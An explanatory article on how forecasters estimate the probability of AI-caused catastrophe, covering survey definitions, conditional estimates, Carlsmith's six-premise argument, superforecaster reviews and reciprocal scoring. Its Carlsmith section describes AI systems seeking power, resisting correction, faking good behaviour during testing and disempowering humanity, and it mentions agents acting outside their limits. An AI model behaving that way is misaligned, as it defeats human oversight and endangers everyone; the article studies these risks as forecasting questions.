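# Low probability estimates of catastrophe from advanced AI: the reasons forecasters give and how the estimates are elicited

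## What the estimates measure

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI), or who forecast world events, have put the probability that it causes a global catastrophe at almost every value between zero and certainty. This probability is informally called p(doom). Forecasters with strong records tend to give low values, from a few per cent down to small fractions of one per cent. Many give low values even when they assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Other well-informed people think those values are far too low. The gap is partly due to real disagreement about machines and societies, but also arises because the estimates refer to different events, dates and assumptions.

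### The public numbers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the best-known recent estimates. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, he disliked the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). His earlier estimate, which appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), was a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither wording specifies a date or a death toll.

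Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, gave a more specific estimate in September 2026, with a definite event and a deadline. In a post backing a public warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company, he put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His estimate is about systems that do not exist yet. In the same post, quoted in PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), he called the risk from current models "low" and said he was worried about rapid advances and AI that improves itself.

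Yann LeCun is at the low end. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the year's incidents of AI agents acting outside their limits on bad system design and poor oversight, and thought they were entirely preventable. He prefers a comparison to a percentage, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In the same article, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%.

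Even one person's estimates can vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, gave 10–20% in August 2026 and added that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two other statements by Hinton: a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and a risk of "more than 50%", given in April 2024.

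The figures also change as other people repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports Amodei's 25% as a chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades. The word "extinction" is partly excusable, since the interviewer asked about p(doom), which people often use to mean extinction, but the time frame is an addition. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly but changes it to "by 2030" a few lines later, which cuts the period by more than half.

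### Which outcome

Organised studies avoid some of this trouble by defining the event in writing, often by a death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the panel's survey of May and June 2026, defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is over 800 million people at the present population. By comparison, the Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive.

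In the same survey, the estimates depended heavily on the threshold. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For an AI-caused catastrophe at the 10% threshold by the same year, the median was 2%. An expert could honestly report either number as the chance of an "AI disaster". A survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland produced an estimate between these two. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that those experts gave a probability of roughly 20% that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that could cost millions of lives. Millions of deaths would be a historic disaster but would still fall short of the 10% threshold by a factor of about a hundred.

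Extinction is a much narrower event than catastrophe. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts debated and forecast threats to humanity. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. Killing nearly everyone is much harder than killing a tenth of humanity, because it requires reaching people on remote islands and in bunkers. Forecasters usually give extinction a lower probability. The XPT superforecasters' median estimates for 2100 were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute.

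"Existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction, though how much broader depends on the study. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes permanent tyranny or stagnation as well as extinction. Such an outcome is hard to turn into a question that anyone could settle, so *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), a structured debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, used a narrower definition, which covers extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. Collapse means that, for at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (about a hundredth of its present level) or the population stays below one million.

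These definitions are a poor fit for loss of human control, the outcome that worries many AI researchers most. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leaves humans disempowered, which doesn't require mass killing. Suppose AI systems come to run the economy and the armed forces, output grows quickly, and several billion people live on in comfort with no say over what happens next. Ord's definition would probably cover this case, but the 10% threshold and the collapse definition would not. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, separates loss of control from mass death in a statement that Axios quoted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Christiano expects a permanent loss of control if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment,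 and adds that in that event "most people could die". Someone could agree about the loss of control but doubt the deaths, and so report a low probability of catastrophe while being very worried. The institute's 2026 forecasts by AI models have a separate question on disempowerment, perhaps for this reason.

### By when

The probability of a catastrophe by a given date is cumulative, so a later date can only raise it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 post, LEAP's median expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Quoting only the 2030 figure can give the opposite impression of the panel from quoting only the 2100 figure.

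If the risk were spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, 5% would come to about 0.7% a decade. Hubinger's figure is more than 10% for a single decade, and for the narrower event that everyone dies. Although the gap isn't obvious from the original percentages, Hubinger's estimate is at least fourteen times higher per decade.

A low estimate may also reflect a belief that dangerous systems will arrive after the forecast's deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 LEAP's experts gave an 80% probability that AGI would exist before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if it does. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a forecast that stops at 2050 would mostly cover outcomes without AGI.

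### Conditional and unconditional estimates

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. The unconditional probability of catastrophe combines two conditional ones, each weighted by how likely its assumption is:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe given no AGI)

Suppose that AI can cause a catastrophe only if AGI is developed. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance this century, and catastrophe given AGI a 2% chance, multiplies the two and arrives at 1%. If impressive AI results then persuade the forecaster that AGI is 95% likely, the estimate rises to 1.9%. Unless the forecaster also raises the 2% figure, further evidence of AI progress cannot push the estimate above 2%.

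Another forecaster might reach the same 1% by a different route:

| | AGI this century | Catastrophe given AGI | Catastrophe this century | The same, once AGI is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AGI would be deadly | 50% | 2% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Doubts that AGI will arrive | 5% | 20% | 1% | 19% |

A survey that covered only the chance of catastrophe this century could not distinguish these two people, even though a single technical breakthrough would put the second among the most worried people in the field.

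So a low conditional estimate needs reasons that hold even if AGI arrives, which rules out the argument that AGI is a long way off. The remaining reasons are claims about how such systems would behave, how much power people would hand them, how hard it is to kill people on that scale, and how societies would react to early accidents. Low unconditional estimates now have to rest mostly on these claims too. For anyone who shares the LEAP panel's 80% probability that AGI will arrive this century, doubt about its arrival can reduce the estimate by only a fifth.

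The XPT asked only for unconditional estimates of extinction from AI, and a follow-up survey asked for conditional ones. Among superforecasters who answered both, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% in the tournament to 1% given AGI by 2070 in the follow-up. Among domain experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar notes that the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI and gave the 5,000 threshold, while the follow-up asked simply for the probability of human extinction. The comparison is therefore loose, but the superforecasters still thought extinction unlikely when they assumed AGI.

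The estimates of LEAP's experts changed more in absolute terms. Their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A low overall estimate can therefore include a conditional estimate that is hard to call low.

Some high estimates are also conditional. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long considered the danger extreme, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. A reader could agree and still give a low unconditional estimate because they expect methods to improve or governments to intervene first.

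The definition of "AGI" in the assumption also matters. In the XPT follow-up it meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation by AI. LEAP's 2026 definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet Field's definition but not LEAP's because it cost too much or did legal work poorly. The XPT follow-up also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined by economic growth, as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. The domain experts'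 median for extinction by 2100 was 6% given AGI but 3% given transformative AI.

### Superforecasters and the scoring problem

The low estimates that attract the most attention come from superforecasters. The label comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran in the early 2010s. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to anyone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of that tournament, and to highly accurate forecasters whom the company Good Judgment later recruited from its public forecasting site.

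Superforecasters are worth taking seriously because they kept performing well, whereas in any large group someone will do well for one year by luck. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others which found that superforecasters' performance persisted over several years of geopolitical forecasting. That is a better track record than most commentators on AI have, but it comes from questions that were mostly about politics and economics and resolved within months or at most a few years. Hadshar finds only limited evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects, long horizons, or unprecedented events, and forecasting an AI catastrophe in 2080 involves all three. There is equally little evidence that domain experts would do better.

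Ordinary forecasting tournaments test accuracy by asking many questions, comparing the answers with events, and rewarding the forecasters who came closest. This method does not work for extinction. Nobody would be left to pay or collect the reward if extinction happened, and otherwise the question stays open until its deadline. A forecaster in 2026 has little reason to care about a payment in 2100.

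Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which forecasts were better. A forecaster who put the probability of extinction by then at 0.38% gave survival a 99.62% chance, and one who said 3% gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the first forecast over the second by a ratio of 1.03 to 1. Against a forecast of 25%, the ratio would be 1.33 to 1. By comparison, a single toss that lands heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by 2 to 1.

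Shendruk concludes that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", since nobody has measured anything and there are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a base rate. This is a fair criticism of the numbers alone, but it applies to 0.1% as much as to 25%. Declining to give a number doesn't avoid the problem either. LeCun thinks any guess here is a wild one, but he is still making a judgement about probability when he ranks AI below nuclear war.

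Researchers have tried several substitutes for scoring long-run forecasts against outcomes. Some look for questions that will resolve within a few years and whose answers should change a person's long-run estimate. For forecasts beyond 2030, the XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring, rewarding participants for predicting what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to think hard and to understand the other side's arguments, but it directly rewards knowledge of other forecasters, and a group can agree closely and still be wrong.

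## Estimates built from a chain of premises

One way to estimate the probability of an event when nobody can score the estimate is to split the path to the event into steps, put a probability on each step, and multiply. The best-known attempt of this kind for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It lays out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Superforecasters later put their own probabilities on the same premises. Comparing these probabilities shows which premises people disagree about, which a single p(doom) figure can't show.

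### Carlsmith's argument

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. Its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. It need not match humans at everything, so this definition is less demanding than most definitions of AGI.

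Carlsmith's worry is that power helps with almost any objective. A system with a faulty objective would therefore have a reason to acquire resources and to resist correction. A nuclear leak is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it. The six premises, with his probability for each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, are:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
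2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
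6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The total is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The 65% for arrival is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. On incentives, he expects planning and awareness to be useful for many of the jobs people want done, but gives a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do those jobs instead.

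His 40% on the difficulty of alignment is lower than his general pessimism might suggest because the premise covers only how systems behave in the circumstances they actually meet. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, because developers select systems for their behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. Training hard against visible power-seeking might prevent much of it, though, and ordinary testing should expose many faults. A system could pass the tests by pretending, but it would need a particular set of incentives, and people will be looking for pretence.

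If that premise holds, Carlsmith thinks damage on the scale of $1 trillion is more likely than not, because some developers will be less careful than others and their rivals will feel pressure to keep up. But he also expects smaller accidents to come first and provoke a response. The prospect of such correction also explains his 40% for disempowerment. A trillion dollars is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the end of human control, and serious failures would probably lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. He cites the decline of nuclear power after a few high-profile accidents as a precedent. Correction could still fail if capabilities rise too quickly, if safe systems cost more and lose out to unsafe ones, or if misaligned systems behave well for years after deployment because open defiance isn't yet worth the risk.

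Carlsmith asks readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. When he assigned low and high values to every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but did not say which premises' probabilities he had changed.

Events since Carlsmith's original estimate bear most directly on his first premise. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) collect expected arrival dates for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, a higher bar than Carlsmith's. The dates run from 2027 to 2047, and the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2032 as of April 2026. Raising the first premise alone to 100% increases Carlsmith's original estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. An earlier arrival also leaves more time before 2070 for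 the later steps, but anyone with a much higher estimate must disagree with him about those steps too.

### The superforecasters' answers

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters working for Good Judgment reviewed Carlsmith's report and answered his questions, each working alone. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. The questions then went onto a shared platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could update their answers a final time in May 2023. Carlsmith published the group's medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The running products below show the probability remaining after each step.

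| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.52% |
| Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.21% |

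The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to twice Carlsmith's. They thought it more likely that APS systems would be feasible and that aligned systems would be harder to build than misaligned ones. Their total is low entirely because of the last three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him.

Most of that gap comes from a premise late in the chain. The superforecasters' figures imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. But Carlsmith gives such a disaster a 40% chance of growing into the loss of all human control, and the superforecasters give it 5%.

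The last premise accounts for another factor of more than two. Someone who doubts it accepts that AI has permanently taken power from everyone but thinks the future may still go well, perhaps because the AI systems have decent aims or lives worth living. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

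The questions were also rather vague. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which the superforecasters' survey closely followed, asked only for "a loose sense" of how likely each claim seemed. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged them. The answers are too imprecise for the difference between, say, 0.2% and 0.5% to mean much.

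### Three totals from one group

The group's published headline estimate was 1%, about five times the product of its median probabilities for the premises. The 1% is the median of the forecasters' final answers to a separate question about the overall probability. That median does not have to equal the product of the medians for each premise. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 80% and 5%, another gives 5% and 80%, and the third gives 5% to both. The median for each premise is 5%, and the two medians multiply to 0.25%. But two of the three people give probabilities that multiply to 4%, so the median overall probability is 4%.

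The difference was reversed in the first round, when the medians multiplied to about 0.9% and the median total was 0.3%. By May 2023 the median for disempowerment had fallen from 13.5% to 5%, yet the median total had roughly tripled. Some of this change must come from people who joined between rounds. Neither the product nor the median total represents a typical forecaster's reasoning from start to finish.

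The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. If AGI arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would lead to extinction, or drastically curtail humanity's future, by 2200. Multiplied together, these give a 2.4% chance. The 40% for AGI and the 80% for APS systems are compatible, since an APS system needs to excel at only some tasks. But Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

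The 2.4% is also consistent with the 1%, because it covers 130 more years and does not require the AI to seek power. If all of the 1% falls in worlds where AGI arrives by 2070, the risk by 2070 in those worlds is about 2.5%, which leaves 3.5 of the 6 percentage points for later. The 0.2% is harder to reconcile, because on the same assumption it leaves about 5.5 of the 6 points for the years after 2070 or for kinds of catastrophe outside Carlsmith's chain. A forecaster could believe that, but it is also possible that people give lower numbers when they multiply many steps than when someone asks them for the result directly.

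The 6% is more useful to anyone who now expects AGI soon. The same group gave AGI only a 12% chance by 2043, and its unconditional estimate was as low as 1% in large part because of forecasts like that.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little towards the superforecasters'. He had read their written arguments and found few that changed his mind. He was unsure how far to trust their numbers without persuasive arguments behind them, especially on long-range questions, where they have little track record. He also already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, so the superforecasters' lower estimates did not surprise him much.

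That last reason has some force, since people should not change their views much in response to news they expected. But Carlsmith accepts that high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, and that their low numbers should therefore make him somewhat less confident. He also questions his first reason, because good forecasters may differ from others mainly in how much weight they give to familiar considerations, and a written review would hardly show that skill.

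### A prize for changing a funder's mind

The Good Judgment project began at the request of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 the fund also offered prizes for analysis that would change its estimates. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead put the chance of extinction or a drastically curtailed future through loss of control at 15%, given AGI by 2070. Anyone whose published work moved this estimate to 7% or 35% would receive $500,000, and larger shifts would earn more, up to $1.5 million. Separate prizes covered when AGI would arrive, and Beckstead put the chance at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100.

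Beckstead defined AGI much as the XPT follow-up did, with the AI's labour costing $25 an hour or less for any job. He described his probabilities as fair betting odds, meaning he would be about equally willing to bet on either side. He found Carlsmith's figures for the premises reasonable, though he thought the total perhaps somewhat low, and said he would probably update if someone persuaded him to change the premises much.

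The superforecasters' 6% was just below the lower threshold, so an essay that fully persuaded Beckstead of their view would have qualified for $500,000. The rules also provided for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries independently, as a check on the fund's impartiality. FTX then went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very likely never be paid. Open Philanthropy ran its own contest in 2023.

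### Uncertainty about each premise

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry posted under the name Froolow, Bates tried to lower the estimate without disputing anyone's view of AI. Bates argued that forecasters go wrong by using a single number for each premise when they are unsure of it by a factor of ten or more. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations.

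Bates surveyed 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises adapted to the prize question. Without any allowance for uncertainty, their answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 worlds, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplying the picks. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulated worlds and 50% or more in about 5%. Bates summarised the results with the geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the answer back to a probability, and got 1.6%.

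The low results are common because the six answers are multiplied together, so one very low answer can bring the estimate near zero even if the others are high. For example, four premises at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% multiply to 1.3%.

Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in judging the prize, objected to the way Bates had summarised the results. The ordinary average of the same simulations was 9.65%, above the 7% threshold. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, he gave the example of a bet that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth taking if a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The geometric mean of odds gives less than 10%, which would lead someone to refuse the bet.

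Rheingans-Yoo is right about betting odds, which the prize asked for. When the draws for each premise are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so being unsure about each premise does not by itself lower the probability. Other participants defended the geometric mean as a good way to combine the forecasts of equally informed people, but that is a different task from deciding what to bet given those forecasts. Bates replied that the choice of average was minor and that the main point was the spread. If the world is probably either quite safe or very dangerous, a funder should try to find out which and plan for both.

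Even the spread of the estimates is open to question. Rheingans-Yoo pointed out that one can describe the same 10% risk as a known 10%, as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as a 10% chance of near-certain disaster. These descriptions call for different plans only if the split reflects a real feature of the world that the funder can discover or cannot control, and disagreement among 42 forum readers may not be such a feature.

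The random mixing also treats each person's answers as independent, although people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about others. Bates acknowledged this problem. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to each of two premises and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If their answers are shuffled independently, the average falls to 25%. This effect may explain part of the drop from 18.7% to 9.65%.

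The survey is more informative about where people disagree. Fourteen respondents described themselves as at least marginally expert, and they differed from the others mainly on whether people could stop an AI system that had started to misbehave on a large scale. Non-experts put the chance of failure at about 50%, while experts put it at 75%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed at roughly the same step.

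### Whether long chains push the total down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks estimates built from a chain of premises are prone to the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. According to the wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each of the last two stages, even assuming he had passed the first four. But a candidate who had passed four stages would already have shown that Silver was wrong about the voters. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint that people judge the later stages using their present beliefs instead of the beliefs they would hold after the earlier surprises.

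This objection bears on the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment. That estimate is conditional on alignment having proved hard, developers having deployed dangerous systems anyway, and safeguards having failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who still expects prompt and competent correction may be imagining today's institutions rather than the ones that let all this happen. However, the damage threshold is lower than it sounds. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and humans kept control of the world through that disaster. So a forecaster could take every earlier step seriously and still think 5% is about right.

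Overlooked links between premises can have the same effect. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that staged estimates come out systematically low and uses Carlsmith's chain as an example. A person who expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly tends to think both that alignment is hard and that a takeover would succeed. Learning that alignment was hard should therefore raise the estimate for a successful takeover, but forecasters easily forget to make this adjustment.

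Forecasters' reluctance to give extreme answers distorts the final estimate more as the chain grows. Ten steps at 80% multiply to about 11%, even if the forecaster actually believed that several of them were 98% likely.

The rest of the objection is that disaster could come by another route. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, praises the report and agrees that the risk is at least 5%, but calls that figure "much too low". His essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* uses "disjunctive" to mean that any one of several failures would be enough. On this view, forecasters should multiply the probabilities of the things needed for survival, not those needed for catastrophe. If survival needs five separate things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, humanity's chance of surviving is only about a third.

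Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He accepts that his total is a lower bound, because systems outside his definition might seek power, or someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and his estimate leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check because he already had the six-premise answer in mind. He makes the stronger point that a shorter argument can hide steps it depends on. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and some events do require many things to happen.

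The Good Judgment project tried to measure the problem by asking reviewers whether the product of their premise probabilities differed from the total they would have given directly. The first-round numbers are only a limited test, because most reviewers' totals match their products, which suggests that they simply multiplied. Two of the AI experts gave totals far above their products. One gave 5% when the product was less than 0.01%, and the other gave 15% when it was 0.4%. These cases fit Yudkowsky's complaint, though both experts may have been counting disasters outside the six premises.

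Estimates that count routes to disaster can also be biased. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone can make almost any event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the chance of each. People seldom add up the chances explicitly. They call the case for doom disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large total. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%, not the 100% that adding them would give. It is lower still if the same failure would open several routes at once.

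## A tournament with incentives

Carlsmith's reviewers judged a single argument about power-seeking AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. It offered prizes and put people who disagreed into the same teams. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run it, explained its origins in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Many people were citing Toby Ord's personal estimates of existential risk, but Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare them with. The organisers then spent about six months defining the questions.

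### Teams, stages and prizes

The final sample had 169 people. The tournament's full report lists 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 who studied long-run risks in general. That leaves 89 superforecasters, though some accounts reverse the two numbers.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate. Finally, the merged groups saw other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

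The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030. They also offered prizes for good written rationales, because they wanted forecasters to persuade each other as well as to be right. Each team summarised its members' main arguments in writing, including the minority's.

### Paying people to predict one another

For long-run questions, the prizes depended on reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) set out in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In the original method, skilled forecasters work in two separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median and earns more the smaller the squared error. In the XPT, participants gave their own estimates for years after 2030 and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, but only those predictions counted toward their reciprocal scores.

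This example uses two invented participants, Priya and Tom, and the question of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. The last column uses squared error in percentage points, as in the original method.

| | Own estimate | Guess for superforecasters | Guess for experts | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10% | 4% | 8% | 19.1 |
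| Tom | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5 |

Priya's guesses miss by 3.62 and 5 points. The squares are 13.1 and 25, which average 19.1. Tom's guesses miss by 0.12 and 1, so he scores far better. The calculation doesn't use his own estimate. Priya could have beaten him by guessing 0.5% and 3% while keeping her own estimate at 10%.

In theory, the best way to predict what able, hard-working people will answer is to work out the right answer, because they will be trying to do the same. Karger and Monrad's paper illustrates this with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A forecaster can answer zero with no effort, reach 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million with serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so any of the three numbers, including zero, could be a stable outcome. But if everyone knows that one of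 the three always does the modelling, the others can only win by doing it too.

The paper also gives a mathematical model of the original method, in which a forecaster who reports the number f receives a benefit of

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the weight of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. More effort buys a more precise clue about θ. The best report is a weighted average:

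f = (α × own estimate of θ + π × expected f̄) / (α + π)

If forecasters believe that everyone else's clues are as unbiased as their own, the two numbers being averaged, their own estimate and the one they expect from others, are the same, and they do best by reporting what they believe. Otherwise the prize gives them a reason to report something closer to what they expect from others. Someone who believes 5%, expects 1% from the others and gives truth and the prize equal weight will report 3%. Someone with the same beliefs who gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth will report 2%.

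Karger and colleagues recognised this danger but expected it to be small among forecasters with strong records, who have less reason to suspect each other of bias. They also considered the case of a forecaster who finds useful evidence and ignores it because the other team won't have seen it. Large teams make it more likely that someone on the other team has seen it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Laziness and collusion between friends on different teams were harder to rule out, and for these they mostly proposed anonymity, visible contributions and monitoring.

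The XPT collected personal estimates separately, which removed the direct reason to move them towards other people's forecasts. But no prize depended on the personal estimates for 2100, the numbers people usually quote. Reciprocal scoring could encourage forecasters to think harder before giving those estimates, but it couldn't reward anyone for getting them right.

It also assumes that careful work leads people to roughly the same answer. In the XPT, after months of work, the two groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight. Predicting those medians therefore required knowing what each group believed as well as knowing about AI.

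### What the method's own tests found

In the 2021 paper's experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another, the reciprocal group, competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. On a secondary measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

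So people who try to predict good forecasters' answers can be about as accurate as people who try to predict what will happen, at least on questions with plenty of recent data. There is no such data on extinction caused by AI, and the experiment can't show how well the method works without it.

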